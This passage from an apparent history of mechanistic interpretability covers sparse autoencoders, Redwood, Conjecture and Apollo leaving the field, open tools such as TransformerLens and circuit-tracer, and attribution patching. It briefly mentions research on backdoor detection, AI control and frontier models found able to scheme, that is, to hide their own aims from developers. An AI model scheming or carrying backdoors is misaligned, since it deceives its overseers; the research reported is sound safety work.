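In 2024 Liv Gorton returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, she trained them on the five early layers the vision team had surveyed, with dictionaries two to eight times larger than the layers. She also corrected small differences between her version of the network and the original so that her results would apply to the original.

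The curve neurons in the 2020 study left gaps in the range of angles they covered. Gorton repeated the study's test on features instead of neurons, using drawn curves of different angles and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no neuron covered, which filled several of the gaps. The network had represented these curves as combinations of neurons, so researchers who looked at one neuron at a time could not see them.

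She also looked at a neuron in layer 3b that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error. When she trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties, that feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This would be expected if the neuron held two features in superposition, though researchers disputed that reading of the vision evidence in 2026. The result also depends on her choice of penalty.

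Gorton presented these results as examples and did not measure how typical they are. To save computation, she first trained the autoencoders for layers 3a and 3b on only one of each layer's parallel branches, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. When she later trained one on all the branches of layer 3b, many features were spread across them. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their weight on a single branch.

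## Groups that left the work, 2022 to 2025

Some of the groups that developed these methods later stopped using them. Redwood Research, which had traced the indirect-object circuit, moved away from interpretability in 2023. Conjecture, which had tested sparse autoencoders ten months before Anthropic published on them, changed its agenda the same year. Apollo Research, a safety organisation founded in 2023, lost the leader of its interpretability team in 2025. Groups may abandon a method because it does not work, but also because they run short of money or decide that another problem is more pressing, so a departure is not necessarily evidence against the method.

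### Redwood Research

Redwood took up interpretability in late 2021, after Anthropic shared its unpublished work on small transformers. Buck Shlegeris, who helped lead Redwood, and Greenblatt discuss what followed in detail in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris chose the field partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a poor reason. He advised the lead author of the indirect-object study to "find the biggest circuit ever".

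By autumn 2022 Redwood Research wanted to do this kind of work with many more people. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau et al., 2022) invited applications for a month-long programme in Berkeley, expected to take 30 to 50 people. Applicants did not need interpretability experience. Participants would spend a week learning Redwood's software for altering networks, then try to explain behaviours of small models. Redwood thought so many people could work in parallel because causal scrubbing gave them a common way to test their explanations.

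One REMIX project found the greater-than circuit that later served as a test case for ACDC. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. The researchers traced the circuit with path patching, using a second set of sentences in which the start year ended in 01. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and pass it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. The last of these MLPs favours roughly the first 50 years after the start.

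To test the circuit, Hanna and his co-authors gave it the real sentence and gave the rest of the model the 01 version. The probability gap between valid and invalid years was 72.7 points, about nine-tenths of the original. When they swapped the inputs, the model favoured invalid years by 36.6 points.

Redwood's leaders were losing confidence in the research while the programme ran. During its winter break in December 2022, Shlegeris wondered whether the work made sense. He had applied causal scrubbing to several published or proposed explanations, and they scored much worse than he expected. Greenblatt felt that papers in the field implied a deeper understanding than anyone had.

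Greenblatt's own research, mostly unpublished, pointed the same way. He studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He rewrote each model's output as a sum of the effects of single words, pairs of words and groups of three, and read a lot of web text to see what each term did. He found many small rules of thumb that corrected one another. The only way he could see to reproduce the models' choices was to train another machine-learning model.

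He had chosen that question because it accounts for a fairly large part of what a small model gets right or wrong, whereas the indirect-object task had looked easy to explain from the start. Shlegeris made this point in the call for REMIX applicants, where he called work on tasks that look easy to explain "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching only where it is easiest to look. He guessed that most of what language models do is more like choosing between "is" and "was".

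Redwood's researchers also struggled to find a practical problem that needed explanations people could understand. In early 2023 they tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model ran. Simple methods did better than elaborate ones inspired by causal scrubbing. Redwood then turned to ways of using AI models safely even if they may not be trustworthy. "I think what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically," Shlegeris says on the podcast. He and Greenblatt also fault themselves for spending too long building methods and software and too little asking simple questions. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research is worth doing, though not for the reasons he had in 2021.

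The indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit and path patching remained in use after Redwood lost interest in them, but causal scrubbing mostly did not. The researchers dispersed but often continued interpretability work. Arthur Conmy went on to automate circuit discovery, and Alexandre Variengien had moved to Conjecture by the time the greater-than paper appeared.

### Conjecture and the polytope lens

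Three months before its autoencoder experiment, Conjecture proposed a different way to handle polysemantic neurons. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that neither neurons nor directions are the right units for describing a network. They objected that directions leave out the non-linear steps. Each ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary, and the boundaries of many neurons divide the space of possible activations into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a region the same neurons stay on, so the network acts as a linear function there.

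A network with one input and two neurons shows why this could matter:

y = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1)

| Input x | Neurons that are on | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | The first | x |
| Above 1 | Both | 2 − x |

Suppose x measures how strongly a feature is present. The output is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 3, so more of the feature reverses the effect. A researcher who knows only which direction represents the feature would miss this, but knowing which region the input falls in would let them read off the rule.

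A commenter on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* objected that every ReLU network divides its activations in this way, including one with random weights. The regions alone therefore don't show what a network has learned. An account based on directions gives a meaning to the directions before and after each non-linear step and treats the step as the computation to explain, so it doesn't assume that the whole network is linear. In the example, x and y would each have a meaning and the table would be the circuit. The number of regions is another difficulty, because 100 neurons can be on or off in as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Researchers would have to group the regions, and would need some other way to decide which ones belong together.

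The polytope lens did not become a standard tool. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder experiment, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, had far more influence, although it went back to looking for directions. In 2023 Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, a plan to design AI systems from the outset so that people can follow their reasoning. The plan suggests that Conjecture's leaders doubted they could explain ordinary networks well enough, even though the autoencoder's first results were encouraging.

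Sharkey had been a research engineer at Conjecture, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. He left to help found Apollo, where Braun later worked too. Some of the people who knew Conjecture's most useful method best therefore took it with them when they left, and Sharkey was already at Apollo when the 2023 autoencoder papers came out.

### Apollo Research and parameter decomposition

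Apollo Research mainly tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, but it also had an interpretability team led by Sharkey. By the end of 2024 the team was dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) pointed out that finding the features in a network's activations does not show how its weights compute them. The team wanted to decompose the weights directly.

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey gives an example of what bothered him about treating features as the basic units. The directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen are somewhat similar, but basic units should have no further structure underneath them. He guesses that the network later does some "German" computation on all three, so they need to be arranged in a way that this computation can use. He admits that the units of computation might also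 turn out to have a hidden arrangement.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), published that February, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and writes the list as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. Apollo measured simplicity by the rank of the matrices in a component, roughly the number of independent input directions it acts on. A small invented layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, 2x₂) shows why all three conditions are necessary.

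| Components | Needed when only x₁ is active | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|
| (3x₁, 2x₂) | 1 | 2 |
| (3x₁, 0) and (0, 2x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁, 0), (2x₁, 0) and (0, 2x₂) | 2 | 1 |

In each of the three rows, the components add up to the original layer. Leaving the layer whole uses only one component, but that component isn't simple. Splitting it into three gives simple components, but two of them are needed to do one job. The middle row does best, and it matches how a person would describe the layer.

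Training begins with random components and repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on some text with all the components added together.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output.
3. Run the network again with only the most influential components.
4. Adjust those components so that the second output matches the original network's.

APD takes a lot of memory and compute, because each component is as large as the whole network. One autoencoder feature for the residual stream of GPT-2 small needs 768 numbers for its direction and about as many to detect it. One APD component for the same model would need 124 million, and a thousand components would need 124 billion. The results also depended heavily on the training settings, so Apollo tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms it already knew. Sharkey estimated that a version might work on larger models in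 three months to three years.

When he gave that interview, he had recently left Apollo and was working at Goodfire. Stefan Heimersheim, another of the method's lead authors, went from Apollo to the safety organisation FAR.AI and left in February 2026 for Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile *Stefan Heimersheim*. Apollo kept working on deception. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research into whether and how future systems will scheme, meaning pursue aims of their own while hiding them from people.

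Goodfire continued work on parameter decomposition after Apollo's team ended. The next version of the method, stochastic parameter decomposition, was more stable and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more reliably. Goodfire then used a further version on a language model with 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. Researchers found algorithms spread across several attention heads and could change the model's behaviour by editing its weights without retraining. Kimi K3, by comparison, has about 40,000 times as many parameters as this model.

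### Why they stopped

Disappointing results best explain Redwood's departure. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate, sets out the case for giving up at length. The sceptics drew on Redwood's causal scrubbing results and argued, much like critics of autoencoders' reconstruction loss, that even GPT-2 small scores well against a crude baseline. They roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5.

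The other side accepted that this was a serious point but doubted that 98% or 99% was necessary. They argued that GPT-4 may owe much of its advantage to a few places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that researchers could study those places directly. They also thought superposition might be causing much of the mess, in which case better autoencoders would help. The sceptics replied that this was a reason to hope for future methods, not evidence from existing ones. OpenAI's later test of an autoencoder on GPT-4 was closer to what the sceptics had feared.

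A shortage of models or computing power does not explain Redwood's decision, because the evidence that worried it came from GPT-2 small and even smaller models, which any group could run. Money is a more plausible explanation for Apollo, which was still looking for regular seven-figure donations at the end of 2024 and said that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. It wanted to become a centre for interpretability outside the frontier companies, with ideas more independent of theirs. Four months later, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* listed Anthropic among the investors. Sharkey was able to continue at Goodfire with better funding, but the company had closer ties to a large laboratory than Apollo had hoped for.

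More urgent work probably influenced all three organisations. Apollo had just tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and found that several frontier models could scheme, and it planned to expand this work. This explains Apollo's priorities better than Sharkey's, since he changed employer but kept the same research programme. At Redwood, urgency is hard to separate from disappointment with interpretability. Shlegeris regrets that the group did not think earlier about what a company would need if it had to make powerful AI safe soon, and interpretability looked worse to him once he had thought about it.

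A history that follows only the groups that stayed would make the methods look better than they were, because groups with poor results are more likely to leave and less likely to publish. A reader in 2023 could find detailed papers on the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, but not Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was", which had found no compact explanation in even smaller models. Accounts by people who left have their own bias. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are looking back after success in other research, and Shlegeris says they had "more negativity in our hearts" than interpretability researchers at Anthropic. Staying does not prove success either. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team kept working but changed its strategy in December 2025.

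## Open code and training programmes, 2022 to 2026

Students still rebuild Redwood's indirect-object circuit as a course exercise, years after the group stopped working on interpretability. They use free software whose design is based on tools that the vision team and Anthropic built for their own use.

### Tools for vision models

Lucid, the vision team's library for feature visualisation, came out in March 2018. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) presented it as a continuation of DeepDream, Google's code for making psychedelic pictures with an image classifier. Lucid came with notebooks that ran in a browser, so readers could reproduce the visualisations without installing anything.

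Making such pictures for every neuron in a set of models could still take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Microscope, the website for looking up neurons, offered pictures already made with Lucid's code, so researchers didn't each have to make their own. Each neuron had its own web address, and according to OpenAI, looking one up took seconds instead of minutes. The address also identified which neuron a claim was about, when researchers were using five versions of InceptionV1.

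Volunteers maintained Lucid but, according to its documentation, did not support TensorFlow 2, the newer version of the software it ran on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to February 2023 and lists the code as archived. Language researchers had little reason to maintain it, because feature visualisation does not transfer directly to text.

### Garcon and the hook

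Unlike InceptionV1, a large language model may be too big for one GPU, or even one computer, so a researcher can't simply open it in a notebook. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's solution, a server that ran the model across many GPUs. Researchers connected to it from their notebooks and controlled it with hooks.

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a chosen point in a model's computation. This pseudocode uses two hooks to do activation patching on the sentence about Mary and John, where the second "John" is at position 10:

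```
function run(tokens, hooks):
    stream = embed(tokens)
    for each layer:
        stream = stream + layer(stream)
        if hooks has a function for this layer:
            stream = that function(stream)
    return scores(stream)

function save(stream):     saved = copy of stream;  return stream
function restore(stream):  stream[10] = saved[10];  return stream

run(clean prompt,     {layer 5: save})
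run(corrupted prompt, {layer 5: restore})
```

The first run saves the residual stream after layer 5, and the second run restores one token's vector from that saved copy. The researcher never edits the model's code.

PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build networks, already had hooks. Garcon named each point where a researcher could attach one, such as "layers.4.mlp.post_activation", and collected the results from whichever GPU held that part of the model. The hook's code ran on the server, which made some experiments much faster. For example, a hook could find the ten texts that most activate each neuron by keeping a running list and discarding everything else. Sending every activation back to the researcher would have been orders of magnitude slower.

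Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied on Anthropic's internal systems, and the company did not release it. Anthropic did publish the code for *PySvelte*, a companion tool for displaying attention patterns in a notebook, with a warning that it was "totally unsupported". The company archived that code on 23 December 2021, the day after it described Garcon. An outside developer later released a modified copy under the same name.

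### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda, the second author of the Garcon article, left Anthropic and tried independent research. In his notes on TransformerLens, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" with the open tools, which were good for running and training models but offered little for examining their internals. In 2022 he wrote his own library, TransformerLens, which was originally called EasyTransformer, according to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

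Nanda credits Garcon's interface as the main inspiration for the library's core features. He could not have built on Garcon's code in public, so he carried over the idea of named hooks, which he had worked with himself.

TransformerLens contained a single general transformer, into which it loaded the weights of GPT-2 and other open models. Hook names were the same in every supported model, so an experiment on one could often run on another after changing one line. By default, the library also converted the weights to an equivalent form that is easier to read, for instance by merging the constants of the rescaling steps into neighbouring matrices, so newcomers did not need to know how to do this. Conmy and colleagues used TransformerLens for ACDC, and Connor Kissane used it to repeat part of the induction-head study.

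But fitting each new type of model into that one general transformer took a lot of work, and any difference from the original was a possible bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes a replacement that leaves the original model as it is and attaches hooks through a small adapter. The library now supports 48 types of model, up from about two dozen at the previous major release, and some 9,000 models in all. Larson plans to remove the 2022 implementation in the next major version. Users can still write much the same experiments, and although he has renamed many hooks, the old names work for now.

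### SAELens, nnsight, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer

Some later tools reused earlier code directly. TransformerLens 2.0 removed support for sparse autoencoders, and the maintainers moved that code to SAELens, a library for training and using them. Joseph Bloom is credited on both libraries.

Callum McDougall's *SAE-VIS* copies the design of the pages on which Anthropic displayed its autoencoder features, showing for each feature the examples that activate it most strongly and its effect on the next token. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied to his announcement that the tool had saved them from building their own. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, used it to make pages for features in open models, much as Microscope had done for vision neurons. SAELens and Neuronpedia now both belong to Decode Research.

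The nnsight library, which Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, David Bau and colleagues presented in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), worked with original models from the start, before TransformerLens changed to that approach. It can also send experiments to NDIF, a shared computing service, so that researchers can study models too large for their own machines. Garcon had solved the same problem for Anthropic's staff in 2021. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an unsigned guide, shows how to use NDIF in a few lines of code, with a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the example. The guide also describes an add-on that gives nnsight an interface in the style of TransformerLens, so that design has spread to a library with separate code.

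In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, which produces attribution graphs. These diagrams show which features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two members of its Fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the tool, and Decode Research built the version on Neuronpedia. By default, its model object inherits from the one in TransformerLens, so it includes every hook (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). The viewer came from Anthropic's research, and one set of features for Google's Gemma 2 came from Gemma Scope. Users can also trace which features raised one token's score relative to another's, using the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used for the names Mary and John.

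Anyone could now trace that inheritance in the code. The link to Microscope is looser. Shan Carter, one of Microscope's three main contributors, co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers, but that does not show that the viewer took anything from Microscope.

### Problem lists, courses and mentors

Nanda published teaching material alongside his library, including a glossary, a reading list and *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He told newcomers that many important problems needed only a small model and a free notebook, and that these problems usually remained unsolved because the field had too few people.

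ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, turned this material into a course. McDougall wrote its interpretability tutorials, in which students code GPT-2 from scratch, find induction heads and then replicate the indirect-object study, with solutions provided. On the funding site Manifund, he called TransformerLens "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". Nanda wrote on the same site that he had paid for two months of work by Bryce Meyer, then the library's maintainer.

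MATS offers closer supervision. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) advertised a full-time fellowship under Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, with a stipend and help with housing. Many earlier participants had started with no research experience. The Anthropic Fellows Program pairs people with the company's researchers. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had led the circuit-tracing research, mentored Hanna and Piotrowski.

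Three people show how this could lead from small models to frontier ones:

- Wes Gurnee published a 2023 study of neurons with Nanda, using TransformerLens. In 2025 he was among the authors of Anthropic's papers tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- McDougall went from ARENA's tutorials and his feature viewer to the same Claude papers.
- Hanna found the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small during Redwood's REMIX programme, and later helped turn Anthropic's method into public code.

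Hanna's case is the least complete, since his published circuit work is still on open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), he and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to study whether models plan ahead. McDougall was more a teacher than a trainee. All three were able and worked hard, and author lists leave out people who took the same courses and then did something else. These careers therefore show that the route existed, but not how often it worked.

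### What newcomers could do, and what they still had to learn

By 2025 a beginner could repeat in a browser several results that had once taken a research group.

| Task | First done by | What a newcomer needed by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Find induction heads | Anthropic, 2021 | A course exercise |
| Test the indirect-object circuit | Redwood Research, 2022 | A course exercise with solutions |
| Trace features behind one answer | Anthropic, 2025 | A web page and a short prompt |

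For the last of these, Hanna and colleagues gave an example that runs on a free online GPU. Anthropic had found that Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" using a representation of Texas. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 also had Texas features. The researchers multiplied these by −4 and boosted California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

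Newcomers could repeat known results much more easily than they could find new ones. They also worked on smaller models. The latest *circuit-tracer* package supports models of up to 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. It works only if someone has already trained a set of features for the model, a step its developers left to other software because of the cost.

Tools therefore carried some tacit skill to outsiders, but not all of it. Software took over steps that people once had to learn from a colleague, such as choosing where to attach a hook or preparing weights for reading. Choosing a good prompt and judging what a feature represents were harder to pass on this way, and people still learned such judgement mainly from each other. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling features and grouping them into readable circuits as "highly manual". Lin also writes that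 Anthropic spent a lot of time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it correctly, even though the code was open. Nanda had needed to work at Anthropic to learn the design that he then made public.

By 2026 AI agents had also taken over part of the procedure. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, wrote that starting an interpretability project took a few dollars and a good prompt. Zach Goldfine, who was working through the ARENA course, built software that directs a coding agent to replicate a published paper on other models. He used it to replicate an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A student could not have done this alone in 2021, though the replication was still a draft and he was asking others to check it.

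### Which questions the tools made easy

Widely used tools also influenced what people studied. Hanna and colleagues noted that much research used autoencoders but little of it assembled the features into circuits. They blamed the software, because there were several libraries for training autoencoders but only one for finding, displaying or testing feature circuits. TransformerLens also influenced which models people studied, since researchers often had to wait for it to support a new one.

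Later projects built on the attribution graphs that circuit-tracer produces. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automatically groups the features in finished graphs without changing how the graphs are computed. Another project, by the physical scientist Michael Kenney, uses a technique from systems biology to search the graphs for recurring patterns. Because both projects start from finished graphs, they miss anything the graphs omit.

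The most important omission from the 2025 attribution graphs was an explanation of attention. The method holds each head's attention pattern fixed, so a graph can't show why a head attended to one token and not another. Understanding induction heads required explaining this, so a researcher who relied on these graphs alone would probably not have discovered induction heads.

Examples spread along with the tools. The Dallas prompt appears in Anthropic's study, in the circuit-tracer paper and in Neuronpedia's demonstrations from both 2025 and 2026. It has become a standard example in work on features, as the Mary and John prompt was in work on attention heads. Reusing it makes methods easy to compare but adds little evidence about how often models reason as they do on this prompt.

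OpenMOSS, another research group, later extended the method so that graphs also include attention features and what makes them attend where they do. In April 2026 Neuronpedia began producing these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. It also added a viewer for a small model that OpenAI had trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, with a warning that nobody had fully validated the work. Stefan Heimersheim and Arnau Marin-Llobet are trying to explain that model's weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the predictions change, and aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. Heimersheim had also worked on ACDC, which measured the effect of removing connections in the same way.

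Neuronpedia became the usual public site for new methods during 2026. In June it opened a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Anthropic had released the code for *headvis* as an unmaintained example, much as it had released PySvelte five years earlier, but this time a regularly updated site offered a version to everyone. The tool scores each head for induction and for attending to the previous token, so the two roles identified in the 2021 model are now standard measurements.

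In July, Neuronpedia added Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers, and within days supported it on ten more models. By October, Kola Ayonrinde, an Anthropic Fellow, had led work on an improved version that incorporated the R-lens, a modification posted on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic released his code, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The following month Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, returning to the kind of unit that Microscope had catalogued in 2020.

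## From patching to attribution graphs, 2023 to 2025

Patching ten million features one at a time in a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 40 years for a single pair of prompts. The attribution graphs that circuit-tracer draws avoid this computation. They came out of two years of work by several groups inside and outside Anthropic. Each step reduced the computation needed or made the result easier to read, but usually added another approximation.

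### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of each patch instead of measuring it. He began the project at Anthropic with Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, and later finished writing it up in his own time. The estimate is

change in metric ≈ (new activation − old activation) · gradient

The gradient lists how much the metric would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. A backward pass computes it, as in training, but for activations instead of weights.

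Take the prompt about Mary and John, and suppose that one head's output consists of only two numbers. The head outputs (1, 3) on the corrupted prompt and (2, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient on the corrupted run is (0.9, −0.3). The estimated effect of restoring the clean output is

(2 − 1) × 0.9 + (1 − 3) × (−0.3) = 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5

If the logit difference was −3 on the corrupted prompt, the patch should raise it to about −1.5. One run on each prompt gives the activations of every head and neuron, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so each further estimate takes only a few multiplications.

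Nanda worked out how much computation attribution patching saves for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each token takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and a backward pass, which together need about as much computation as four runs, so it is about 30,000 times faster. The 40-year figure was for 150 million runs, one for each of ten million features at each of 15 tokens. At about eight seconds a run, attribution patching would take about half a minute, not counting the time to compute the features.

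Attribution patching treats everything after the patch as linear, so it works best when the patch makes a small change. Nanda compared it with real patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Its estimates were close to the real results for the outputs of single heads and of most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. He recommended using it to find candidates to test with stricter methods.

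*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components. The scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. But they ranked the connections well enough to recover most of the components in circuits that people had found by hand.

### Where the estimate fails

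The estimate can go badly wrong where a curve is flat. Once one token has nearly all of a head's attention, a small change in its score makes almost no difference. Suppose the proportion that a head gives to "Mary" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, and the metric is 4 times that proportion. On the clean prompt s is 6 and the proportion is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt s is −2 and the proportion is 0.12. Inserting the corrupted score therefore lowers the metric by 3.51. But the slope of the curve at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching gives

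(−2 − 6) × 0.0025 × 4 = −0.08

and the score appears not to matter.

In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found many misses of this kind in Pythia-12B, an open language model. The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, included Nanda and Rohin Shah, who had reviewed the vision team's articles in 2021. The misses were concentrated among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores. Nanda had found the estimate good for queries and keys in GPT-2 small, but that result did not hold in Pythia-12B.

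Their fix recomputes the attention proportions exactly for each changed score and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. In the example this gives (0.12 − 0.998) × 4 = −3.51, which is exact because the rest of the example is linear. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two ordinary runs.

Other misses occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second number by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. They then run actual patching on the highest-scoring components to remove false positives. They also patch random groups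 of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Another repair, integrated gradients, comes from older research on which input words matter most to a model. It averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example, five evenly spaced points ending at s = 6 have an average slope of 0.0973, which gives an estimate of −3.11. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used it to score all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on six tasks. The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching, though real patching still sometimes did better. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. That weakens the 2023 evidence, which relied on such overlap.

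Two papers from 2026 address these errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, so a few real patches can remove most of it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* accounts for the curve's bend by adding the next term of the approximation, which takes one extra calculation.

### From heads to features

A list of the most important heads and neurons explains little if nobody can interpret them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined attribution patching with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They then wrote each activation as

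activation = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

The error is whatever the autoencoder missed, between 1% and 15% of the variance. Keeping it in the sum leaves the model's output unchanged and lets researchers see how much of an answer depends on parts they have not explained. Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of every feature and every error term, kept those above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. Attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, as they might have expected from Nanda's results, so they averaged gradients over ten points.

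Marks and colleagues tested the method on grammar. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance on such tasks, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favors features, because one error term can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the circuits did much worse.

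The circuits also had to be made smaller before people could read them. For sentences like the one about the athlete, the published circuit has 86 nodes and reproduces about a fifth of the model's performance above a baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same gap between the circuits that score well and the ones that people interpret. The small circuit is still informative because some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the intervening clause ends, which is where the model needs the subject's number.

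Marks and colleagues also used their features to repair a classifier. They trained it to predict people's professions on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, and its accuracy on balanced data was only 61.9%. A person then looked through the circuit and removed features that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy rose to 88.5% without any new labelled examples.

### Replacing the MLP layers

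Autoencoder features describe what enters and leaves an MLP layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Thousands of neurons lie in between, and the influence of one feature on another depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer. It reads the layer's input x and produces the layer's output from a few active features:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

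MLP(x) ≈ b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input. With transcoders, a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later layer through a fixed weight, the dot product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction the second reads. If the first writes (3, 4) and the second reads (1, −0.5), the weight is 3 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 1. Elhage and colleagues had multiplied output weights by input weights in the same way for attention heads in 2021.

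*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) turned this into a method for tracing circuits. The paper, written outside Anthropic, credits a discussion with Anthropic's Joshua Batson for the idea of investigating transcoders, and thanks Joseph Bloom for advice on SAELens. Nine months later, Batson's team published its own graphs and described their core logic as essentially the same as the 2024 paper's.

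The main change in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) was the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In many models the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify information to keep it from fading. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes graphs much shorter, but if the original model does use the chain, the shorter graph misdescribes the model.

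A replacement model uses these features in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
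| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The group tested only on prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

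### Drawing a graph for one prompt

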